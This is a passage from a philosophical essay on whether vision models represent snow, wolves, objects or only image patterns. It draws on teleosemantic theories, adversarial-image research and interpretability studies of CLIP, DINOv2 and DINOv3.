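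Karen Neander instead holds that a state represents what it has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system isn't sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. It did respond to small, dark, moving things, so its state represents those. Our unit isn't sensitive to wolves, since a wolf on bare rock doesn't activate it. It responds to snow, so it represents snow, and its response to the husky is correct. But if a faulty chip made it fire at a green lawn, it would misrepresent the lawn as snow, much as a frog with a damaged brain will snap at an experimenter's hand.

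Neander also has an answer to the problem of the white pixels. A system responds to snow by responding to white patterns, and not the other way round. For her, the content is the far end of this chain, the snow, provided that selection favoured the response to it. That works well for animals, which live among the things they see. It is less clear that it works for a model that encounters only image files. If the engineers had trained it on computer-drawn scenes, snow would have played no part in the training.

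Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, that is in almost the same position as the classifier. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. The mutants like this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski finds this absurd, because the mutants may never have seen a snorf and would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there.

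A husky on snow is to the classifier what a red flag is to the kimu. Millikan accepts the result about the kimu, and Carolyn Price defends it on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing a sunrise. But content can serve purposes other than making behaviour seem reasonable. Someone trying to predict the classifier's mistakes will do better to treat the unit as a snow detector, since they can then expect trouble with huskies in winter and wolves in summer. This favours Neander's description of the unit, though Millikan's explains why training connected a snow detector to "wolf".

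Fodor thought that cases like the frog's undermine the whole approach. If flies and small, dark, moving things always go together where frogs live, then snapping at either is equally useful, and natural selection cannot determine which of them the state represents. The standard reply is that selection favours a trait *for* the property that caused its success, as it favoured hearts for pumping. This reply helps only when one of the properties made no causal contribution, but in the frog both contributed, because it got fed *by* detecting small, dark, moving things.

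The same holds for the classifier. The unit lowered the loss because it responded to a white pattern, which came from snow, which accompanied wolves. Every step helped preserve the unit's connections during training. Nicholas Agar would include all the relevant properties, so that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. By analogy, the unit would represent something like a wolf in snow, and would be right about the snow but wrong about the animal when shown the husky. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau accept that there may be no definite answer in cases as simple as the frog's. That seems reasonable for a single unit in a classifier, which has nothing resembling separate beliefs and desires.

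### Training compared with natural selection

Teleosemantics applies to the classifier only if training can give a unit a function. The process that creates functions need not be biological evolution, but it must not depend on anyone's intentions if functions are to explain original intentionality. Papineau and Dretske allow that learning can create functions. Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection even if it only keeps some things and discards others, without copying them, as happens to connections in a growing brain. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training language models can also create functions.

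The resemblance is easiest to see in the arithmetic. Let *a* be the unit's activation, which is 1 when there is snow and 0 otherwise, and let *w* be the weight that connects it to the score for "wolf". Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to "wolf", and let *y* be 1 if the photo's label is "wolf" and 0 if it is "dog". For the loss described earlier,

∂L/∂*w* = (*q* − *y*) · *a*.

For a snowy photo, the gradient of the error with respect to the snow weight is *q* − 1 if the label is "wolf" and *q* if it is "dog", where *q* is the probability of "wolf" that the model gives the photo. The program therefore raises the weight after a snowy "wolf" photo and lowers it after a snowy "dog" photo. Photos without snow leave it unchanged. If nothing else distinguishes the 500 snowy photos, of which 480 are labelled "wolf" and 20 "dog", their gradients add up to 480(*q* − 1) + 20*q*. This total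 is zero when *q* = 0.96, so training settles where the model gives any snowy photo a 96 per cent probability of "wolf". The connection between snow and "wolf" is there because of what it did in the past, which is the kind of history that gives hearts their function.

Training differs from natural selection in other ways. Natural selection needs a population of rival variants, some of which die out, whereas the training program has one set of weights and calculates the direction of improvement without trying out rivals. Training is closer to selection in Garson's looser sense, but he still means a process that keeps some existing items and loses others.

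A more serious difference is that training rewards the model for matching the label, whether or not the label is correct. The formula contains an activation, a probability and a label, but nothing that records whether the photo shows a wolf. If a careless worker had labelled a hundred huskies "wolf", training would have rewarded the model for repeating the mistake. If the engineers had swapped the two labels throughout, the same snow detector would have ended up pushing the output towards "dog". Strictly, then, the unit lowered the loss only if someone had labelled the photo "wolf", whereas a fly feeds a frog whatever anybody calls it. Millikan's theory gives the unit the content "wolf" only because the people who labelled the photos were mostly right, and they were following their own understanding of the word. The unit's content therefore looks borrowed from them. A defender could say that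 the program only compares numbers and doesn't use anyone's intentions, but the labellers' intentions determined those numbers.

Self-supervised models, which need no labels, avoid this problem but raise another. If a model is trained to fill in missing patches of an image, the most direct description of its states' function is that they help predict pixels. Representing snow might help with this, but the error signal measures only how accurate the predicted pixels are.

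On Nicholas Shea's theory, learning can create functions directly. Roughly, a system has the function of producing an outcome if it does so across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if feedback, natural selection or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival has helped to stabilise that outcome. An internal state gets its content from a correlation that explains how the system performs this function. The theory then explains the system's successes by correct representation and its failures by misrepresentation.

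If the classifier's task is to output "wolf" when a photo shows a wolf, the unit's correlation with wolves explains its success on most photos. Its correlation with snow matters only because snow tends to appear in photos of wolves. The unit then represents a wolf, and the model failed on the husky because the unit misrepresented it. But if the task is to match the labels that people gave, the unit represents something about labels. The theory allows for learned content, but to apply it we still have to say what the system learned to do.

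### A network that nobody trained

Suppose a random number generator produces, by coincidence, weights identical to those of the trained classifier. Nobody trained this second network or copied it from the first, but it gives the same output for every photo, and its unit also fires at the husky on snow.

Donald Davidson described the human version of this case in 1987. Particles collide in a swamp and accidentally form an exact duplicate of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends notice no difference, but Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If content depends on a history of selection, he has no thoughts about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

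Defenders of teleosemantics have two main replies to the intuition that Swampman's states have content. Dretske tries to weaken it by imagining a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the level in its "tank". Nothing ever gave the gauge a job that it could fail to do, so it isn't broken, though we are tempted to say it is. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions are not the right evidence. People in 1700 would have called any liquid that looked like water "water", but water turned out to be H₂O. Content may likewise turn out to depend on history, even if Swampman seems to have it.

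The replies are easier to accept for the network than for Swampman, because much of the resistance in his case comes from consciousness. If he has a brain identical to Davidson's, it seems that he would have the same sensation of red, and then something would seem red to him. Few people suppose that a small classifier has sensations, so there is less reason to object to saying that its accidental twin represents nothing.

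Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend Shea's answer for artificial systems. Shea agrees that Swampman has no settled content when he first appears, but thinks he would acquire some as he interacted with the world and learned from feedback. A robot that keeps learning could acquire content in the same way, but the accidental classifier could not if its weights stay fixed, because it never learns from anything.

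According to teleosemantics, the unit represents a wolf in the trained network and nothing in its accidental twin, even though the two networks have the same weights and produce the same activations. No experiment on the networks themselves could show this difference, so researchers would have to know where the weights came from. Fodor's conditions apply equally to both networks because they concern what would cause what at a given moment.

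### Outside history or inside structure

*Externalism* is the view that content depends partly on things outside the system. Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism about AI in *Making AI Intelligible*. They imagine that a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's weights, which don't help, and then explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases to match scores given by human assessors. With other training data, the same initial program could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever take this causal history as the starting point for explaining why the output is about credit risk. They also argue that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely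 on human beings and need adapting to fit machines.

On this approach, the classifier's output "wolf" could be about wolves even though the network detects only snow. People in 1700 recognised water by its look and taste and could have mistaken another liquid for it, but many philosophers think their word referred only to H₂O. If the output works the same way, it is false when applied to the husky. This doesn't settle what a unit inside the network is about. In the SmartCredit example, Lucie points to a number in the middle of the network and asks what it means about her, and the bank tells her that only the network as a whole means anything. An externalist might therefore hold that the output falsely represents a wolf while the unit correctly represents snow, or that the unit has no content of its own. But the externalist must also explain why the network's history links the output to wolves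 and not to snow, since the 480 photos contained both. The obvious answer is the label, but then the output's content again seems to be borrowed from the people who labelled the photos.

The opposite view is that a network's internal structure determines what its states represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes theories on which a state represents something because the relations among internal states mirror the relations among things outside the network. Similarly, a point on a map gets its meaning from its position relative to the other points.

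Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested a version of the idea that a network's structure fixes the content of its states. He observes that the same string of bits can be an image or a sound file, depending on the program that decodes it, whereas a brain state of seeing a red square could not equally be the experience of a green triangle. He measures ambiguity as H(*I*|*R*), the uncertainty left about the interpretation *I* once we know the representation *R*. If structure fixes content, this uncertainty should be low even for someone who knows only the network's connections.

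Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output units, one per digit. He shuffled these units so that their order did not show which digit each one stood for, and calculated how similar each unit's incoming weights were to those of every other unit. He then compared this table of similarities with a reference table averaged from five networks whose units he could already identify. A program tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten units and chose the one that fitted the reference best.

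This method correctly identified every output unit in networks trained with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some units during training (here 20 per cent of those in the hidden layers). In networks trained in the standard way, it identified 38 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The two kinds of network were almost equally good at recognising digits, so we can infer little from a network's performance about how clearly its structure identifies its outputs. In a separate test, Lässig could also estimate how far an input unit's pixel lay from the centre of the image, with better results for the networks trained in the standard way.

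The experiment shows that training leaves a consistent pattern of relations, which can be enough to tell a "3" unit from an "8" unit. It does not show that the pattern makes the unit mean "3". The program succeeded because it had a reference whose labels came from people. Without that reference, it could have detected that two networks shared a structure, but not that the structure concerned digits.

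Lässig's method also fails on our classifier, which has only two outputs, "wolf" and "dog". When he used only two output units, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity between two units is the same in both directions, so the method can't determine which unit is which.

Some researchers have found that large models trained on different data develop similar internal relations, and have suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that similarity between models cannot solve the disjunction problem. Two models might agree perfectly because both detect snow. They also cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity, and that much of the reported convergence disappeared after correcting for this.

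Another internal approach looks at the role a state plays in a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that almost carries out the steps of a simple circuit in which one variable represents whether two inputs are the same. If the corresponding part of the network takes the value for "same" when the inputs differ, and the network gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that it has misrepresented them. This makes internal error clear, but whether our unit is in error depends on which circuit we choose. The engineers wanted the circuit "if there is a wolf, output 'wolf'". The network follows that circuit imperfectly, and under it the unit has misrepresented the husky. But the circuit "if there is snow, output 'wolf'" describes the network better, because the network follows it perfectly, and under that circuit the unit is correct.

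*Readout Representation* (2025) defines what a state represents by the input that someone could recover from it, rather than by its causes. We could recover from our unit alone that there was snow, but not which animal stood in it. This again suggests that the unit represents snow, although a method that picked the most likely scene would also include a wolf.

### Images that fool the model

An *adversarial image* is one altered to make a model give a wrong answer, often through changes too small for people to notice. Suppose tiny changes to the pixels in a photo of a poodle on grass make a classifier output "wolf". The photo has no snow that the model could have treated as a sign of a wolf. Either the model has made an error about the poodle, or it has correctly detected a pattern that people cannot see.

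In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave evidence for the hidden pattern. They made tiny changes to images so that a trained classifier put each one in the wrong category, then relabelled each image with that category. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. New classifiers trained only on this collection did far better than chance on ordinary photos with correct labels. So the changes must have contained patterns that also go with cats in ordinary photos.

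If that is what happens to the poodle, the case is like the snow, except that we can't see the pattern. On Neander's theory, a state that training shaped to respond to the pattern represents the pattern, so the state is correct. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a wolf, because the pattern helped in training only when it came with wolves, so the state is mistaken. It makes no difference to either theory that we can't see the pattern, just as it makes no difference that we can't see the magnetic field that guides the bacteria.

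Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial images exploit quirks of a particular classifier rather than patterns in the data. More recent work has looked for the source of such quirks in *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If each feature is a direction in the space of activations, a space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents 1,000 features there must let some overlap. When the directions for two features are 80 degrees apart, moving the activations by 1 along one also moves them by cos 80°, or about 0.17, along the other. An attacker who combines many small shifts of this kind could make the network register "wolf" without adding anything to the image that is associated with wolves.

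Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, present four lines of evidence that superposition, an efficient way of storing information, may be a major or even the main cause of adversarial images, though they note that researchers do not agree on the mechanism. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also argue that superposition can make models vulnerable. A later version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proposes that the same mechanism explains why an attack on one model often works on another. Shared hidden patterns would also explain this transfer, so it does not show that the models are detecting something real.

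However, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, 2025) reports that training a model to resist adversarial images can increase the number of features it represents while making it more robust. This is evidence against superposition always being the cause of vulnerability to such images, because we would then expect packing in more features to make the model easier to fool. The effect depended on the task's difficulty and the network's capacity.

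When interference causes the wrong answer, it is much harder to argue that the model is accurate about something. The state that normally goes with wolves occurs because of an overlap in storage, as it might if a researcher had set the activation by hand. Millikan's and Neander's theories would both count this as misrepresentation, provided that training gave the state a content. Since a wrong answer to an altered photo could come from either kind of case, researchers have to test whether the alteration contains a pattern that predicts the category in ordinary photos.

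## Whether vision models represent features, objects or only image patterns

Many researchers call an internal state a representation only if it carries information about something and the system uses that information. They can test the first condition by trying to read the information from the state, and the second by changing the state and seeing how the system responds.

### Reading a state and changing it

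A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read another model's activations. To test whether a layer of the wolf classifier registers snow, they freeze that model, run labelled photos through it and record the layer's activations for each photo as a list of numbers *x*. Then they fit a list of weights *v* and a constant *b* so that *v* · *x* + *b* is positive for snowy photos and negative for the others. If the probe also works on new photos, the layer carries information about snow.

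The information must also be in a fairly simple format, since the probe only adds up weighted numbers. Baker and colleagues distinguish format from information. The signals leaving the eye contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to extract it. A powerful enough probe could do this kind of processing itself. It might even detect the snow from the raw pixels, in which case its success would provide very little evidence about the model.

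Even a simple probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Baker and colleagues give the example of a network trained only to name an object's category. Linear probes recovered the object's pose from the middle layers, though not from the input or the output. The network may use the pose to work out the category, or it may not have discarded the pose yet.

An intervention can help to decide between these possibilities. Neuroscientists say that an area of the monkey brain called MT represents motion partly because altering its activity changes which way a monkey judges a field of dots to be moving. Interventions on a network are much easier, since researchers can overwrite any activation and then run the remaining layers as usual. If *v* has length 1, they can remove the snow signal by replacing *x* with

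*x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*.

This changes only the component along *v*. If the "wolf" score then falls for photos of wolves in snow, the classifier was using something encoded along *v*.

Probing a unit and activating it directly can suggest different contents for the same state. A probe would link the wolf classifier's snow unit to snow, which fits Neander's theory. Activating the unit would make the model output "wolf", which fits Millikan's. These experiments can therefore show that a state is a representation without settling what it represents.

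### Steering a model's features

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor target for an intervention. Researchers therefore look for better components using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large stock of features, with only a small share of them active at a time:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*n*₁ + *f*₂*n*₂ + … + *b*.

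Each *n* is a fixed direction in activation space, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current patch.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and OpenAI trained them together so that a picture and its caption would produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with captions such as "A photo of a tabby cat" and picks the closest match.

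Joseph and colleagues steered CLIP by setting one feature at a time to a fixed strength in every patch of an image, then measured how the model's probabilities shifted across a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their score is the sum of the squared shifts. If a feature moves all the probability onto *n* words equally, the score is *n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*, so a score above 0.10 roughly means the effect falls on fewer than ten words. Of the 12,000 features examined in one late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability onto a single concept, and one feature pushed CLIP strongly towards "dragon". In a sample of a quarter of the layer's features and neurons, steering features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering single neurons reached about 50.

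Most features failed the test, and the failures are hard to interpret. As Joseph and colleagues point out, a feature may have no effect on the output, may work only in combination with others, or may stand for something that no word in the vocabulary captures. The successes also call for some caution, because the experiment turned features up as far as they would go, possibly well beyond their level for any real photo. It therefore shows how a feature can affect the output, but not how it normally does.

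Suppressing a feature that is already active gives better evidence of how a model normally uses it. Joseph and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background tends to indicate the kind of bird. CLIP classified the birds better when they suppressed its features for land and water, so the backgrounds must have been affecting its answers.

In another steering study, *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis and Li (2025) strengthened whichever features were already active in an image, which improved CLIP's accuracy on nine image datasets by up to 4.12 per cent. Amplifying only selected features, in an experiment meant to find the upper limit, produced gains of up to 21.44 per cent. The features that matter most for reconstructing a layer's activations are evidently not always the ones that help with the task.

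Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, thought the evidence did not justify believing that, in general, a network's parts stand for individual aspects of its subject matter. Duede proposed treating the whole network as a highly idealised model in which most parts have no such interpretation. Since about 11 per cent of features in these results were steerable, Duede's doubt is still reasonable for most of the layer but hard to maintain for the "dragon" feature.

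### The apple and the word "iPod"

In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar in CLIP. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, one neuron responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

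The neuron seems to respond to a theme that connects three different things: a spider, the printed word "spider" and a superhero. This appears to go beyond detecting image patterns, because a photograph of a spider has almost no pixels in common with the printed word. But nothing in the neuron's response distinguishes a spider from a mention of one.

CLIP's errors confirm the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note, which CLIP classified as an iPod. Dollar signs added to a picture of a poodle activated the finance neuron and made CLIP choose "piggy bank". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives another example, a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" overlaid eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent.

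When CLIP labelled an apple with a paper note reading "iPod" as an iPod, it may have registered both the apple and the word correctly and gone wrong only because it had to choose one short caption. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a picture containing the word "iPod" often does have a caption about iPods. Users soon reported that CLIP made far fewer of these mistakes when the options included fuller descriptions, such as an apple with a piece of paper on it that says "iPod". The interventions by Joseph and colleagues also support this explanation. They suppressed features that responded to writing, which defended CLIP against such attacks better than earlier methods had. Suppressing a feature adds no information about the object in the picture, so wherever this restored the right answer, CLIP must already have had that information.

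Newer vision-language models answer in sentences and can describe an apple with a note on it, so the apple is a less informative test for them than it was for CLIP. But their image networks are often CLIP or something like it, and a fluent description doesn't show whether the internal states that produced it represent the word separately from the object it is written on.

### Constancy through changes of light, distance and angle

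Snow at dusk sends different light to a camera than snow at noon. If a state responds to both, but not to white sand, it is more plausibly about snow than about a white pattern. This idea is central to Tyler Burge's account of perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), which holds that a system perceives only if it has *perceptual constancies*, capacities to represent a thing or property as the same despite large changes in the stimulation it causes. Without them, a system merely registers what happens at its surface. By this standard, Dretske's magnetic bacteria register the field around them but perceive nothing.

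The light that reaches the eye from a surface is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the share the surface reflects. A white wall that reflects 90 per cent of 100 units of light sends back 90 units, and so does a grey card that reflects 20 per cent of 450 units. A system with colour constancy has to represent the two surfaces as different shades even though they reflect the same amount of light. It also has to represent the wall as the same shade when the light falling on it rises to 450 units and it sends back 405. Size is ambiguous in a similar way, because a child three metres away takes up as much of the picture as an adult twice as tall at six metres.

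A network that ignored brightness altogether would respond the same way to the wall in sun and in shade, but it would lack constancy because it could not tell the wall from the grey card. Developers train some self-supervised models to respond alike to different crops and recoloured versions of one photo, which can teach a model either to correct for the lighting or to ignore colour.

In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models with 236 experiments, using mostly photographs and videos. The experiments tested, for example, whether models recognise that a plate seen from the side is still round or that a distant car is still as large as a near one. Average accuracy was 72 per cent for shape, 59 per cent for colour and 58 per cent for size. Accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in the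 number of weights. It ranged from below 20 per cent for some small models to above 90 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those two models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them several times, so the averages are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

Even high scores would not show whether a model represents an object's features or only image patterns. A language model may answer that the plate is round because plates usually are, even if its image network has not represented this plate's roundness. Some of the tests also came from classic psychology experiments, which may be described in a model's training data. Sun and colleagues ask whether the models have "functional" constancy, a real stability through physical changes, or only "correlational" constancy, which comes from having seen many similar images. A more direct test would vary the paint and the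 light independently, look for a state in the model that followed the paint, and then change that state to see whether the answer changed with it.

### Which features belong together

Burge's criterion applies to properties such as colour as well as to whole objects. A model might represent red, blue, square and circle without representing which colour goes with which shape. Suppose it represents a scene by adding up one list of numbers for each feature. A red square beside a blue circle then gives

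red + square + blue + circle,

and a blue square beside a red circle gives exactly the same total. Four probes could detect the four features perfectly, but no probe could tell the scenes apart. Psychologists call the task of linking features to the right objects the *binding problem*. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, complain that research on neural networks has concentrated on whether features are decodable and neglected how they are linked. They propose measuring the links with a score based on the angles between the parts of activation space that encode different concepts.

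Models do sometimes attach features to the wrong objects. An image generator asked for a dog and a cat with different accessories may put sunglasses and a sun-hat on both. Vision-language models have had trouble with scenes in which only a combination of features distinguishes one object from another. Declan Campbell and colleagues argued in 2024 that such binding failures explained why the models of that time did badly at counting and other tasks with several objects that people find easy. Some researchers trace the failures to interference between the internal codes that tie features to objects, which would mean the models bind features, but unreliably.

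People also have trouble binding features together. They are slow to find a target defined only by a combination of features, and patients with Balint's syndrome can perceive features but not put them together. So errors in crowded scenes don't show that a system has no representation of objects.

### Whether two patches belong to the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for binding inside the models. They divided each photo into 1,369 patches and trained a probe to judge from the activations *x* and *y* of two patches whether both lay on the same object. The probe multiplied the two together and computed the probability

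*P*(same) = σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*),

where *W* is a table of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For the large version of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, the probe was right 90.2 per cent of the time. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6 per cent, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects.

The probe did better than one that first assigned each patch to a category such as "car" and then compared the categories. In a picture of several red cars and a red boat, the middle layers distinguished one car from another. In a picture of four identical cars, the differences between corresponding patches formed a separate cluster for each car. Since the cars looked the same, the model could separate them only by position and surroundings. This modest ability requires more than a list of the features in the picture.

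Li and colleagues also took the part of each patch's activations that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They then retrained a small network to outline individual objects from the altered activations. Its score, which measures how much its outlines overlap with the correct ones, fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. When they instead gave all the patches of an object the average of this signal, the score rose to 37.0 per cent. These changes show that a newly trained network can use the signal. DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675 after the shuffling, which is better evidence that DINOv2 itself uses the signal. The shuffling may have damaged other information too, since Li and colleagues had to assume that the probe separates binding cleanly from other features. They do not claim to have shown that binding causes good performance.

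A year later Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined where such probes succeed. When researchers pick two patches of one object at random, the patches tend to lie near each other. A probe could therefore get a high score just by linking neighbours. Singal found that the probability of judging two patches of one object to be "same" falls with the distance *d* between them, roughly as

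*P*(*d*) = *a*e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*.

The first term shrinks over a distance set by λ, and *c* is the minimum that remains however far apart the patches are. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. As a result, accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5 per cent for the smallest objects but 61.6 per cent for the largest. If a dog fills the photo, for example, the model may bind its ear to its eye but not to its tail.

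The floor seems to reflect what kind of object the patches show. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and matching the pairs for distance or size made little difference. Comparing the similarity of the patches' activations gave a gap only about half as large, so the probe had picked up more than overall resemblance. Much of what looked like a representation of a particular dog may therefore be a combination of the patches being close together and both showing a dog.

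The two studies differ on where in the network objects of the same class are most confused. In their picture of the cars, Li and colleagues saw DINOv2 group patches by individual object in its middle layers and increasingly by class towards the output. Singal measured this confusion across many photos and found that it was largest halfway through DINOv2, at 13.5 points, and fell to 4.0 points at the last layer. Singal examined just four layers and calls this part of the work preliminary, but Li and colleagues' account of the later layers rests largely on a single image.

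### How people group the same scenes

A probe learns what counts as one object from human annotations, so its success partly reflects a standard that people supplied. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people's performance on an object-grouping task. Seventy-two students kept their eyes on a dot at the centre of a photo while a second dot flickered elsewhere, and pressed a button to indicate whether the dots were on the same object. The experiment used 255 photos, each with four placements of the second dot, for a total of 1,020 different trials.

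The students were right 90 per cent of the time. They answered faster when both dots were on one object. They took longer if the dots were far apart on the same object, but distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. They also slowed down when the two dots lay on parts with different textures, or when the scene contained several things of the same category.

Adeli and colleagues trained a small network to make the same judgements from each model's last layer, using about 30,000 other examples. Accuracy was highest with DINOv3, at 91.9 per cent. They also trained networks to predict how long people would take on each trial. The best predictions again came from DINOv3. These reproduced both the advantage for dots on one object and the effect of distance, but were less accurate than the consistency between people would allow.

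To see what made some models more human-like, Adeli and colleagues took the patch under the central dot and checked whether the patches most similar to it lay on the same object. Across nine models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how well the model predicted human response times. That is a small sample, and several of the models share a training method. But Adeli and colleagues also retrained four models that had been trained on category labels, so that the similarities between their patches would match DINOv3's. The retrained models' grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points, and they predicted people's response times better than before.

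The results agree with those of Li and colleagues about the DINO models but not about some others:

| Training method | Li and colleagues: best layer (always "different" scores 72.6%) | Adeli and colleagues: last layer (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Category labels | 84.2% | 70.6–72.2% |
| Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 80.7% |

In one study, training on labels produced clearly better grouping than training to fill in hidden patches, but in the other it produced worse grouping. The studies used different model sizes for these two methods and different probes, but the choice of layer probably matters too. The label-trained model in Li and colleagues' study grouped patches best about two-fifths of the way through its layers, which testing only the last layer would not have shown. Information about which patches belong to which dog is of little use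 to a network that only has to output "dog" at the end.

Slower responses to distant dots may mean that human attention spreads gradually through an object. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) proposed this in an earlier analysis of the same data, *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*. They built an algorithm that starts at the central dot and repeatedly adds neighbouring patches similar to those it has already reached. The transformer provides only the similarities, and the researchers added the spreading. So a model can predict how long people take without going through the same process over time.

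### Objects that persist out of sight

Psychologists usually mean more by representing an object than grouping the patches of a still picture. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, distinguish "things", which a perceiver picks out as individuals, from "stuff", which is represented through overall statistics of texture and material. When a golden ball rolls behind a box, people continue to represent it. If something of another colour comes out the other side at the right moment, they may see one object that has changed colour. Psychologists call the representation that survives such changes an *object file*.

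Peters and Kriegeskorte concluded that feedforward convolutional networks, which analyse each frame separately, lack any concept of an object and represent things as stuff. Later evidence on grouping suggests this is too strong a claim about all feedforward vision models, since DINOv2 separates identical cars in a single picture. But their conclusion still holds for object persistence in any model that processes one image at a time and keeps nothing from the last. Once the ball is fully hidden, no patch shows it, so a model with no memory can't distinguish a box that hides a ball from one that doesn't.

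Singal found that partial occlusion makes no difference to binding once objects are matched for size, but this concerns only the patches that remain visible. A test for object files would need a model that takes in video or remembers earlier frames. Researchers could then look for a state that tracks a ball while it is hidden behind a box, and change that state to see whether the model predicts that the ball will come out somewhere else.

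### The argument from similarity

Some philosophers think that no amount of grouping by similarity is enough to represent an object or a kind. The argument goes back to Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano, who used it in his *Logical Investigations* against the empiricist theory that we form general ideas by noticing what things have in common and ignoring their differences.

A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape. An account of how a mind forms the idea of red has to explain why the mind groups the two red shapes by colour. The explanation is circular if it relies on the mind already having the idea of colour. If the explanation is instead that this resemblance is like others the mind has noticed, we have to explain in what respect those resemblances are alike, which starts a regress. Jerry Fodor argued similarly that having similar content presupposes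 having the same content.

Cameron Buckner proposed in 2018 that convolutional networks abstract in just the way the empiricists described. Many of them use *max-pooling*, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring responses and so discards the exact position of a pattern. In 2023 a philosophical argument combined this proposal with Husserl's objection:

1. Concepts have identical content on each use, or we could not reason with them. "All dogs bark" and "this is a dog" imply "this barks" only if "dog" means the same in both.
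2. Convolutional networks build their contents out of similarities.
3. Similarity presupposes identity and cannot produce it.
4. So these networks have no concepts, and cannot represent objects as objects, unless a second system supplies symbols for identity, "all" and "some".

On this view, a network could represent something dog-like, but never a dog.

The regress depends on the idea that something must settle the respect in which things are similar before they are grouped, but a network can group things without this. Suppose a filter subtracts the green value of a patch from its red value. The result is high for the red square and the red triangle and low for the green triangle, so the filter groups them by colour. Its weights determine the respect of similarity, and the error signal produced those weights without first comparing any resemblances. A defender can correctly reply that this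 explains how the network sorts shapes but not what its states mean. But causal and teleological theories try to explain meaning by what a state responds to or is for, and neither of these is a similarity between contents. Premise 2 assumes without argument that such theories fail.

The experiments give premise 2 some support as a description of how models group patches. Adeli and colleagues could predict human grouping from similarities between patches, and Singal's probes tended to merge two objects of the same class, as we would expect if models grouped patches largely by resemblance. The four identical cars are a partial exception, because DINOv2 kept them apart even though they looked the same. A defender might reply that position is another way in which patches can be similar. That reply works for a still picture, but it also means that the model can't use position to determine whether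 a car in the next picture is the same car.

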